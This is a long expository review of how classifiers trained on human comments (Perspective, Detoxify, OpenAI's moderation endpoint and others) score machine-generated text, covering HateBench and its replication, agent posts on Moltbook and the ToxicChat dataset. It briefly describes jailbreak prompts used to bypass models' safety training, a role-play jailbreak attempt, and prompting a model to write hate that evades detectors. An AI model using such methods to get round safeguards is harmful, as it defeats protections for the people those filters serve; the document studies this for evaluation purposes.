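# How well classifiers trained on human text judge machine-generated and agent text

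## What these classifiers learn from human text

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category, such as "abusive" or "not abusive". Newspapers and social platforms adopted classifiers in the 2010s because people were posting more comments than moderators could read. AI developers then began running them on the text used to train language models (programs that write by predicting the next word), on the requests people send to the trained models, and on the models' replies. Some developers now also use them to check the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running programs and changing files.

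Many of these filters are comment-trained classifiers, meaning they learned from posts or comments that people wrote and other people labelled. A chatbot's reply differs from an argument under a news article, and an agent's list of commands differs even more. Whether a classifier can still judge these kinds of text accurately depends a good deal on what it learned from the comments.

### From comments to a score

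In *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon built a classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia and published the data. They started from 63 million comments on talk pages, where editors discuss articles. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, a majority of annotators saw an attack in only 0.9%, or fewer than 350 comments. To get more examples, the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around each block. Of these, 16.9% were labelled as attacks. Attacks make up 11.7% of the full labelled set, about thirteen times the rate in the random sample.

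At least ten paid crowd workers labeled each comment for whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. The researchers had tried several phrasings of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. They also removed workers who got fewer than 70% of test questions right. Agreement was still modest. The workers' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, which is about usual for this kind of task.

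Ten answers then have to become one training target. If seven of ten workers call a comment an attack, its label can be either "attack", by majority vote, or the fraction 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both and found that training on fractions gave a better classifier, even at predicting the majority vote. The choice also changes what the score means. A model trained on fractions predicts what share of annotators would call a comment an attack, while one trained on majority votes predicts how likely it is that most of them would.

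Last comes the fitting. An encoder turns each comment into numbers, and the model combines those numbers into a probability for each possible answer. Training adjusts the model so as to shrink a penalty called cross-entropy:

H(y, ŷ) = −Σ yᵢ log ŷᵢ

Here y is the annotators' distribution of answers and ŷ is the model's. For the comment that seven of ten annotators labeled an attack, the penalty is smallest when the model gives "attack" a probability of 0.7. After training on many thousands of comments, the model can produce a number between 0 and 1 for text that no annotator has seen.

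*Ex Machina* used a crude encoder that counted short runs of characters, which suits online comments because people misspell swearwords in many ways. The best version of the classifier still gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless comment about 97% of the time (this figure is called the AUC), and it did about as well as the pooled judgement of three crowd workers. Later classifiers use better encoders, often pretrained language models such as BERT or RoBERTa, but the other steps are much the same.

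This procedure teaches the model which words and spellings went together with a "yes" from annotators in arguments between people on one website, but not what harm is. The model learns from the comment alone because Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately left out the author's history and the surrounding discussion, so that others could probe the model by typing in examples and could use it outside Wikipedia. But leaving out context can affect the labels. Jigsaw, the Google unit where Thain and Dixon worked, later took part in research on this. According to the summary on Jigsaw's *Research* page, a significant part of the labels can flip when annotators lack the context, though giving classifiers the context did not seem to improve them.

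The other large collection comes from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that shut down in 2017. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes it as around 2 million comments written on independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, each labeled with the proportion of annotators who objected to it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues report in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) that 8% of 1.8 million comments were toxic. Their raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and also noted which identity groups were mentioned in 450,000 of the comments.

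### What counts as toxic

Jigsaw's own category, "toxic", is broader than "personal attack". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a ...". The paper uses 127,820 labelled Wikipedia comments.

Jigsaw gave its annotators a looser definition of toxicity than the one it gave to users. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, reconstructed how Jigsaw built its classifier and found that it told crowd workers to mark comments as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave the conversation or put them off giving their view. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that a comment must meet both conditions under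 the public definition but only one under the instructions. A cheerful obscenity between friends doesn't meet the public definition, because nobody is going to leave over it, but an annotator could properly mark it toxic for being rude. The model learned from the annotators' labels, so the instructions are a better guide to its behaviour than the public definition.

Even the part about leaving is a doubtful description of how people behave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds made people spend less time there. Annotators also disagree systematically. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) compared raters of different identities, and by Jigsaw's account, a rater's identity had a statistically significant effect on how they labeled comments about identity.

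Neither wording mentions danger. A recipe for poison can be polite, and a reader who wants one has no reason to leave the discussion. A low toxicity score for such a recipe is therefore correct for the question that annotators answered, though it may be useless to someone who runs a chatbot.

### Perspective and other familiar classifiers

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free web service. A website sends it a short text and receives a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women who had been targets of Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. The *New York Times* shared 16 million moderated comments, which Jigsaw used to build a separate set of models with labels such as "inflammatory" and "likely to reject". Rieder and Skop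 also stress that the main toxicity score measures how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, a distinction users easily miss. Jigsaw advised against using the scores for fully automatic moderation.

The model behind the service changed several times. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single multilingual model that processes the raw bytes of a text instead of using a fixed vocabulary of words. This helps it handle emoji, mixed languages and deliberate misspellings. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and it became a standard measurement tool in research.

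Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved, there is less demand for a standalone tool of this sort, and Jigsaw is turning to new challenges. It is not offering users direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text to preserve some record of its behaviour, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models.

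Detoxify is an open-source classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it carries over Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, including the looser labels. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which inventories eight detectors, lists "Detoxify (Original)" as trained on Wikipedia comments and "Detoxify (Unbiased)" as trained on both Wikipedia and Civil Comments.

TweetHate, a RoBERTa model trained on several collections of tweets, is meant to detect discriminatory or pejorative speech about a person or group, so it should not flag text that is merely rude.

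OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that gives separate scores for several categories of unwanted content. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. It also describes an active learning pipeline, in which a model helps pick examples for people to label next, to catch rare kinds of harm. The later version in *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), omni-moderation-latest, takes images as well as text. Shen and colleagues understand the endpoint as a tool for text that people send to OpenAI's models or receive from them, and their inventory gives no training data for it. Like a comment-trained classifier, it takes in text and returns scores, but it may not have learned from the same sort of writing as Detoxify did.

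### Guard models and general-purpose judges

Two newer families, guard models and general-purpose judges, also classify text. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further, on examples of one task) to label prompts, replies or actions as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are examples. A general-purpose judge is an ordinary large language model that has no special training for the task and labels text by following written instructions.

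| | Learned from | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment-trained classifier | People's posts or comments, with annotators' labels | Usually one short text without its context | A score between 0 and 1, often one per category |
| Guard model | A language model's general training, then examples of safe and unsafe prompts, replies or actions | A prompt, reply or action, often with a written policy | A safe or unsafe label |
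| General-purpose judge | A language model's general training only | Any text that fits, with instructions | Whatever the instructions ask for |

The written policy is the biggest practical difference. Perspective's definition of toxicity is built into the model, so a user who disagrees with it can do little except change the threshold. With Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, the user can supply a definition along with the text. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but note that whoever writes the prompt now chooses the definition, and that people track prompt versions no more carefully than they tracked model versions. The families can also fail for different reasons. When Detoxify flags a harmless sentence, the cause is probably the old comments it was trained on or their labels, whereas a guard model's mistake may come from the policy or from the examples of unsafe chat it was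 trained on. An error rate measured on one family is therefore at best weak evidence about another.

Developers use classifiers at three points in the life of an AI system. Before training, they score a large body of text and remove what the classifier flags. Of the 241 papers on Perspective that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used it this way. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later because the removed text is missing from the training data. Once the system is live, a classifier screens incoming requests and outgoing replies, and a false alarm means that somebody doesn't get an answer. Developers and researchers also use classifiers to evaluate models. In 61 of the surveyed papers, researchers used Perspective to label language models' output or to find provocative inputs for red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to learn how it fails. Shen and colleagues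 report that OpenAI measured the toxicity of GPT-4 with its own moderation endpoint before launch.

### Counting the mistakes

To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a text. Each decision then has one of four possible outcomes. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 comments, of which 120 are harmful. The counts below are invented, but the share of harmful comments is close to that in the labelled Wikipedia set.

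| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Harmless | 44 | 836 | 880 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful (96 out of 140, or 0.69). Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags (96 out of 120, or 0.80). The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags (44 out of 880, or 5%). A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate and usually raises precision, but it also lowers recall.

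F1 folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.74. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Some researchers, including Shen and colleagues, instead report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for the harmful class and the F1 for the harmless class. The harmless comments in the table are numerous and mostly easy, with an F1 of 0.96, so the macro-F1 is 0.85. The two formulas give different scores for the same classifier, so comparing papers requires checking which one each used. Any of these figures can also hide much higher error rates for texts that mention certain groups or use certain dialects.

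### When the text changes

These figures hold for the data they were measured on. Distribution shift means a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on, and the term covers at least three distinct situations.

Machine-generated text may be worded differently from the human text a classifier learned from. Shen and colleagues had six language models write about 34 identity groups and labelled the results by hand. Among the samples they judged not hateful, 17% of GPT-3.5's contained profanity, compared with 53% of GPT-4's, which sometimes used it as praise. Swearing is decent evidence of abuse in comment threads, but it was much weaker evidence in GPT-4's samples, so false alarms increased. The natural fix is to train on examples of the new wording, since a person would still label these texts the same way as before.

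The share of harmful text, or base rate, may change even when the texts themselves look the same. In the Wikipedia data, attacks make up 11.7% of the labelled set but only 0.9% of the random sample. In 10,000 random comments, about 90 would be attacks. The classifier from the table, with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, would catch 72 of them and also flag about 496 of the 9,910 harmless comments. Its precision would drop from 69% to 13%, although it would be as good as before at telling attacks from harmless comments. A stricter threshold would recover some of the precision but miss more attacks.

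The meaning of "harmful" may also change. The polite poison recipe is an extreme case, but the meaning varies even among people reading ordinary comments. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked pilot participants what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive". About one in ten of those asked about "toxic" mentioned comments that were unconstructive or off topic, while nobody asked about "hateful" did. Classifiers trained on labels for different words therefore learn to detect slightly different things, and adjusting the threshold can't correct this. Correcting it requires new labels or, for a guard model, perhaps a new policy.

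In their main survey, Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each comment, and they disagreed in some way on 85% of them. That figure probably overstates the disagreement on an ordinary feed, because the researchers deliberately chose many comments from the score ranges where raters tend to split. But even where Perspective was most confident, putting the likelihood of toxicity at 90%, only half of the participants agreed.

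## Hateful text and social posts written by language models

HateBench, the benchmark behind the profanity figures in the previous section, uses machine-generated text to test classifiers trained on people's comments. Shen and colleagues built it because AI developers who relied on these classifiers assumed that tools trained on people's posts could also judge a model's output, and nobody had thoroughly tested this assumption.

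### How the benchmark works

The researchers used six short prompts. In three, they asked a model to say something good, something positive or simply something about an identity group, and in the other three they asked for something toxic, harmful or negative. They sent each prompt three times for each of 34 groups to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and to four smaller open models (Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT). Since most of the models tend to refuse requests for insults, the researchers also ran every prompt inside two jailbreak prompts, which are texts meant to bypass a model's safety training. They collected 11,016 outputs in total.

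Three of the researchers labelled the outputs. Two read each one, and the third resolved disagreements. They followed the United Nations definition of hate speech, which covers language that attacks or demeans people because of who they are, so swearing alone doesn't count. They discarded 3,178 refusals, leaving 7,838 samples, 3,641 hateful and 4,197 not hateful. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.846, against 0.45 for the crowd workers who labelled the Wikipedia comments. Expertise probably accounts for some of the difference, but the task was also easier, because a model asked to praise or insult a group usually writes something plainly kind or hostile.

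Jailbroken models wrote 3,301 of the 3,641 hateful samples, so most of the benchmark's hateful text comes from models under heavy instruction. Both jailbreak prompts also require more than two swearwords in every sentence, which complicates one of the study's main findings.

The researchers searched Hugging Face, a site where people share models, and found 62 hate speech detectors. Seven of them accounted for 97% of the downloads, and they kept the four whose definition of hate was close enough to the study's own. TweetHate was trained on 13 collections of tweets, HSBERT also on tweets, and BERT-HateXplain on posts from Twitter and Gab. LFTW was trained on examples that people wrote or altered to fool earlier versions of it. The researchers added Perspective, two versions of Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation endpoint. From Perspective and Detoxify they used the "identity attack" score, which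 fits their definition better than the more familiar toxicity score, so the results are weak evidence about the toxicity score. None of the eight is a guard model like Llama Guard or a general-purpose judge.

### The scores and the drop on GPT-4

The F1 figures below are macro-F1, while precision and recall are for the hateful samples. The last three columns give F1 on GPT-3.5 samples, GPT-4 samples and a set of posts written by people.

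| Classifier | F1, all machine text | Precision | Recall | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, GPT-4 | F1, human posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.892 | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.852 | 0.807 | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW | 0.825 | 0.793 | 0.845 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.774 | 0.867 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.715 | 0.895 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
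| Detoxify (Original) | 0.782 | 0.724 | 0.858 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.814 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the better classifiers carried over to machine text quite well. Shen and colleagues take this as support for the developers' practice. However, the precision and recall figures imply that Perspective flagged about 22% of the harmless samples and TweetHate about 8%. In a chat service where nearly every reply is harmless, a 22% false positive rate would be unworkable.

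Perspective's F1 was 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from GPT-4. The F1 of OpenAI's endpoint fell almost as much, while TweetHate's hardly changed.

Shen and colleagues give two causes. One is unusual wording, which they measured in three ways:

- The Coleman-Liau index, which estimates the school grade a reader needs, was 12.4 for GPT-4 and 10.0 for GPT-3.5.
- Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds the text, was 46.8 against 37.5.
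- The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was 0.123 against 0.100.

The other cause is profanity in harmless samples (53% for GPT-4 against 17% for GPT-3.5). In one example, GPT-4 used a couple of half-censored swearwords to praise women's talent for multitasking, and OpenAI's endpoint flagged the text as hate. Perspective's accuracy on harmless samples fell from 0.815 to 0.463.

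The profanity explanation fits the numbers better. Perspective caught about 94% of the hateful samples from GPT-3.5 and about 98% of those from GPT-4, as estimated from its F1, its accuracy on harmless samples and the number of samples of each kind. But it also flagged 54% of GPT-4's harmless samples, up from 19% for GPT-3.5. For Perspective, Shen and colleagues' own figures conflict with their suggestion at one point that detectors are unable to identify hate speech from more capable models.

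If strange wording made the text hard to classify, classifiers would probably miss hate as well as raise false alarms. The wording measures are also questionable. A type-token ratio as low as 0.1 must come from pooling many samples, and the ratio falls as the pool grows because common words keep repeating. GPT-4 contributed fewer and shorter samples than GPT-3.5, which would raise its ratio even if its vocabulary were no richer. Half-censored swearwords are unexpected strings of characters, so perplexity may partly be another measure of the profanity.

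A smaller part of the drop in F1 comes from the proportion of hateful samples, not their language. About 72% of GPT-3.5's usable samples were hateful, compared with 31% of GPT-4's. If Perspective had made errors at the same rates on both models' text, its F1 on GPT-4 would still have fallen to about 0.84. False alarms account for the rest of the drop, to 0.621.

It is less clear that the swearing was GPT-4's own habit. The jailbreak prompts required it, and GPT-4 may have followed them more closely than GPT-3.5 did, even when asked for a compliment. In that case the drop shows how Perspective handles friendly obscenity, but it is poor evidence that text from newer models is harder to classify in general. A separate score for the GPT-4 samples written without a jailbreak would help to settle this. The study compares jailbroken and ordinary output only for all six models combined, where OpenAI's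 endpoint scored 0.814 and 0.798 respectively.

TweetHate's score held steady, which shows that a classifier trained on comments doesn't have to do worse on machine-generated text. Training on tweets can't fully explain this, because HSBERT was also trained on tweets and its score fell from 0.813 to 0.606. Variety in the training data may matter more. TweetHate was trained on 13 collections, and LFTW, trained on examples that people kept making harder, had the second-best score on GPT-4 text. Shen and colleagues observed that these two classifiers also held up better than the rest on unfamiliar human datasets.

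### Lower scores on human posts

In HateBench, all eight classifiers scored lower on human posts than on the machine text as a whole, even though they were trained on human posts. HateBench took its human posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a set of 39,565 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter that covers the same identity groups. OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.852 on the machine text and 0.632 on the human posts, while TweetHate scored 0.864 and 0.742. GPT-4's samples were an exception for Perspective, which did slightly better on the human posts than on those samples.

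To find out why, Shen and colleagues plotted 1,000 samples from each source with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. The human posts were more scattered than the machine samples and partly overlapped with them, and GPT-4's samples lay furthest from the human ones. The overlap may explain why the classifiers work on machine text at all, but not why they would work better on it than on human text. t-SNE usually keeps near neighbours together but doesn't reliably preserve distances between clusters, so the plot is weak evidence that GPT-4's samples differ most from human posts.

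The bluntness of machine-written text is a more promising explanation. A person arguing on Reddit may hint, joke, quote somebody else's slur, or insult one individual in terms that may or may not refer to a group. A model told to say something toxic about a group usually does so directly. The researchers describe their simple prompts as a best case for the detectors.

They also ran a small test that bears on this. They asked GPT-3.5 for harmful statements that hate speech detectors would not catch, and labelled 100 samples from this and one other elaborate prompt. On the evasive samples, Perspective caught only 64% of the hate and Detoxify (Original) 55%, while TweetHate and OpenAI's endpoint still had F1 scores of about 0.9. When the prompt instead told the model to pose as a racist and give its general impressions, Perspective's F1 was 0.893. So bluntness does seem to flatter the weaker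 classifiers, though 100 samples can't say by how much. (Deliberate rewording of hateful samples to evade a classifier does far more damage, and a later section takes it up.)

The two datasets also differ in ways unrelated to who wrote the text. More than 11,000 crowd workers labelled the human corpus, while three specialists who could discuss the definition labelled HateBench. Noisier labels lower even a perfect classifier's score. Scores also depend heavily on which human dataset is used. Detoxify (Original) scored 0.737 on held-out Wikipedia comments, the kind of text it was trained on, but 0.595 on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. OpenAI's endpoint scored 0.999 on HateCheck, a published set of test sentences that Shen and colleagues think may have been part of its training data. Scores on human text ranged from 0.54 to 0.999, so a different comparison set could easily have reversed the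 result.

The choice of thresholds may also have skewed the comparison. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* and found thresholds such as 0.356 for Perspective in the original study's released files. Such a precise value looks fitted to data, and if it was fitted to machine samples, the classifier would be at a disadvantage on human posts.

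Given these problems, there is little evidence that machine text is easier to judge than human text. HateBench shows only that prompted insults and compliments are easier to tell apart than the comments in one social media collection.

### The 2026 replication

Becker and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from its description because the original code for generating and labelling samples was unavailable. They reran the classifiers on the original 7,838 samples, then generated new ones with the same prompts. They added OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b and a small Mistral model to the six original models. After removing refusals, they had 10,953 new samples. They also tested omni-moderation, the newer version of OpenAI's endpoint, alongside the older text-moderation.

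The two papers' F1 scores can't be compared directly. Shen and colleagues report macro-F1, while the replication's figures match the F1 for hateful samples alone. The table below gives F1 for hateful samples for both papers, with Shen and colleagues' scores converted using their precision and recall.

| Classifier | Original samples, Shen and colleagues | Original samples, Becker and colleagues | New samples, Becker and colleagues |
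|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI text-moderation | 0.849 | 0.838 | 0.824 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | not tested | 0.838 | 0.891 |
| Perspective | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| LFTW | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.816 |
| HSBERT | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.795 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.785 | 0.802 | 0.809 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.724 | 0.811 | 0.814 |

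On the original samples, the replication's results match the original results very closely, more so than they appear to in the replication's side-by-side comparison. Only Detoxify (Unbiased) changed much, with its recall rising from 0.760 to 0.917. This may be because Becker and colleagues chose each threshold to maximize F1 on the same samples they were scoring.

The difference in formula also accounts for the apparent improvement on GPT-3.5's samples, where Becker and colleagues report higher scores for every classifier. Most of these samples are hateful, which raises an F1 that counts only the hateful class. Perspective's score rose from 0.878 to 0.933, but its original result converts to about 0.93, so its performance hardly changed. On GPT-4's samples, its original result converts to about 0.61, and the replication found 0.613.

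The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 therefore held up on the old samples. Becker and colleagues could not check it on new ones because GPT-4, which had written 321 hateful samples in the original study, now wrote none. It refused or otherwise declined 1,137 of 1,836 requests. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS-20b also produced no hateful samples and declined more than 1,500 requests each. GPT-3.5 wrote fewer than half as many hateful samples as before because only one of the two jailbreak prompts still worked on it.

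The lack of hateful samples from those models suggests that they resist two old, published jailbreaks, though a newer jailbreak might work better. It also seriously limits the evaluation of the classifiers. Without hateful samples, recall can't be measured, and F1 for the hateful class doesn't measure how well a classifier separates hate from harmless text. The 315 harmless samples from GPT-5-nano could still yield a false positive rate, which would be useful given what happened with GPT-4. Becker and colleagues nonetheless conclude that performance remains significantly worse on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5", which their data can't support for GPT-5. All of the hateful samples in the new set came from five of the original models and from Mistral's, which wrote 1,253 of the 5,054.

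Becker and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose judge, instead of people to label the new samples. Its labels matched human labels on 86.4% of the original samples and on 87.6% of 900 new ones that the researchers labelled by hand. TweetHate, the best classifier, was about as accurate on the original samples, so the labels used to score the classifiers contain roughly as many errors as the best classifier makes. Differences of a few hundredths between classifiers on the new samples therefore mean little.

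Omni-moderation's first place is especially doubtful. It led by more than 0.05 on the new samples, which an OpenAI model labeled, but came slightly behind TweetHate on the original samples, which people labeled. Becker and colleagues suggest that it led because OpenAI made both Omni-moderation and the model that labeled the new samples.

The replication also found low scores on human posts. TweetHate scored 0.663 and Perspective 0.484, both lower than on GPT-4's samples. Most classifiers scored at least 0.1 lower than in the original study, probably partly because the formula changed. The replication used the same corpus of comments, so its comparison also has the problems of the original.

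### Posts by agents on Moltbook

Posts on Moltbook are closer to ordinary machine-generated conversation than HateBench's samples, which are answers to a researcher's prompts. Moltbook is a Reddit-style site, launched in late January 2026, where AI agents write posts and comment on each other's. Owners configure their agents, and people can post through agent accounts, so a person may have written or influenced a given post. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) cites an estimate that a majority of active accounts may involve human influence.

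In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this writing was harmful, using 44,411 posts from before 1 February. Three of them had worked on HateBench, but here they used a broader scale with five levels. "Safe" covers normal discussion, and "edgy" covers mild provocation. "Toxic" covers insults, harassment and hate speech, "manipulative" covers tactics such as love-bombing, fear appeals and demands for obedience, and "malicious" covers scams, privacy leaks and instructions for abuse. They found that the combined share of toxic, manipulative and malicious posts rose when the site was busy, reaching 66.71% during the peak hour on 31 January.

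*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) applied the same scale to about 2.5 million posts and comments. It started with 44,376 posts that two human experts had labelled independently, with GPT-5.1 as a further check. A model then turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers grouped the embeddings of the labelled posts into 20 clusters for each label, then gave each new post the label of the nearest cluster centre. This method labelled 3.1% of the items as toxic, 17.3% as manipulative and 7.2% as malicious.

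The expert labels are a good basis, but the researchers' description of their method gives no error rate for the millions of labels derived from them. Some of the derived labels may be wrong because embeddings capture what a text is about, so a warning about a scam can have an embedding close to that of a scam. The procedure marked 48% of all posts and comments on economic topics as malicious and only 0.2% of those on politics as safe. This pattern could reflect the content of Moltbook, which had a great deal of cryptocurrency spam, or a method that partly measured topic instead of harm.

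10a Labs had a language model sort 228,684 posts in two steps, first as benign or not benign, then by type of harm. Their definitions closely follow those of Jiang and colleagues. They found 3.7% of posts toxic, 12.9% manipulative and 1.5% malicious. Experts reviewed about 400 of the labels and found the model reliable except on manipulation, where disagreements were most common. The experts were reviewing labels the model had already assigned and used what they found to rewrite its instructions, so the review was not an independent test. A cybersecurity specialist also checked the posts flagged as malicious, which can catch false alarms but not malicious posts that the model labeled benign.

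The two estimates of toxic content are close, while the estimates of malicious content differ almost fivefold. Some of that difference may be real, since Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and covered more weeks. But insults may well be easier to label consistently than scams.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, used keywords and pattern matching to find safety-related themes in 28.7% of posts and count 15,915 attacks. Word lists can't easily separate an attack from a discussion of one. One of their examples of an attack is a post about a flaw in Moltbook's voting system that includes working code to exploit it. They describe the post as both a bug report and an attack tutorial.

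*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) compared 48,315 human comments from 120 Reddit discussions with GPT-5.2's continuations of the same discussions, some of which it wrote while playing characters based on real users. The human comments were the most toxic, followed by those of the AI characters and then by posts on Moltbook. This is compatible with the high rates of harm in the other studies, because most of the harmful material those studies found on Moltbook was manipulative or malicious. Such posts don't need to be rude, so they can get very low toxicity scores, like the polite poison recipe.

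None of these studies appears to have compared the output of a classifier trained on human comments with human labels on Moltbook posts. The classifier's error rate on text that agents write for each other is therefore unknown. Low measured toxicity could mean that the agents are rarely hostile, that the classifier misses their kind of hostility, or both. The comparison would not be hard to run, since Jiang and colleagues' dataset is online and Detoxify is free to download.

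## Requests to chatbots, their replies and their reasoning

For conversations between people and chatbots, that comparison exists. Several groups have labelled such text by hand and then tested classifiers on it.

Requests to chatbots differ from comments in a thread mainly because people are asking questions or giving instructions, not offering opinions. Abuse in a comment is usually visible in the text, but the harm in a request may lie in what the answer would contain. Replies are also hard to judge because a chatbot may repeat a slur to translate it, explain a poison's effects to a worried parent, or name the crime it is refusing to help with.

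### Real requests, labelled by hand

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the first toxicity dataset built from real conversations with a chatbot. It contains requests that people typed into a public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. It includes only the first message of each conversation and leaves out messages that were very short or not in English. Of the 10,166 requests, 7.1% are toxic, including jailbreak attempts, which make up 1.75% of the set. In one jailbreak attempt, a user politely asked Vicuna to pretend to be "Peebo", a fictional bot with no ethical restrictions.

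Four of the researchers labelled the requests. They agreed on 96% of a trial batch of 720, which is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each marked 7% of requests as toxic at random would agree about 87% of the time. To save work, the researchers counted requests with very low Perspective scores as harmless without checking them, after the trial suggested that this would miss only one toxic request in 48. If anything, this overstates Perspective's accuracy, since any toxic requests among them count as harmless.

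They then tested four existing classifiers on half of the data. F1 scores in this section are out of 100 and, unless noted, cover only the harmful class.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3 | 1.2% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint (2023) | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6 | 10.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 34.6 | 8.1% |
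| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 11.6 | 60.5% |

Perspective's figures suggest that it flagged about eleven requests, ten of them correctly, when roughly 370 were toxic. HateBERT, which was trained on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities, mostly flagged requests that weren't toxic. Its precision of 6.3% is slightly worse than flagging requests at random.

### One encoder, different training data

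These classifiers differ in design, size, threshold and training data, so the table can't show which of these explains their scores. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment. They trained separate copies of one encoder, RoBERTa-base, on different datasets, which they had cut down to manageable sizes. They used the same recommended training settings for every copy and evaluated them all on the same test. They repeated each training run five times to average out chance. Since the training data was the main thing that changed, it is the most likely cause of any large difference in the scores.

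| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreak attempts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 | 4.7% |
| ToxiGen (statements written by GPT-3) | 20.4% | 61.3% | 30.5 | 80.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (sentences from the web) | 36.9% | 67.5% | 47.7 | 37.7% |
| ConvAbuse (conversations with three earlier chatbots) | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 | 32.3% |
| Six outside datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 | 5.1% |
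| ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 | 83.5% |

The copy trained on Jigsaw comments reached an F1 of 28.4, and the copy trained on chat requests reached 72.1. A copy trained on the pooled outside datasets still scored lower than the one trained on chat requests. It also did worse than the copy trained on ConvAbuse alone, although the ConvAbuse copy's score varied a lot from run to run.

The two copies' training data differed in labels as well as texts. The chat-trained copy learned from labels by the same people who labelled the test set, and they counted jailbreak attempts as toxic. Jigsaw's annotators had no such rule. Jailbreak attempts are about a quarter of the toxic requests. Without them, recall would be roughly 24% for the Jigsaw copy and 64% for the chat copy, assuming the test half has the same mix as the whole set. So the rule explains only a little of the gap. Other differences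 in labelling may explain more, but testing that would require relabelling one of the datasets under the other's rules.

The 72.1 is probably also too high for any other chatbot. Lin and colleagues split the requests at random, so the training and test halves come from the same website and the same two weeks, when users may well have been pasting in the same popular jailbreaks.

### Why public data was not enough for OpenAI

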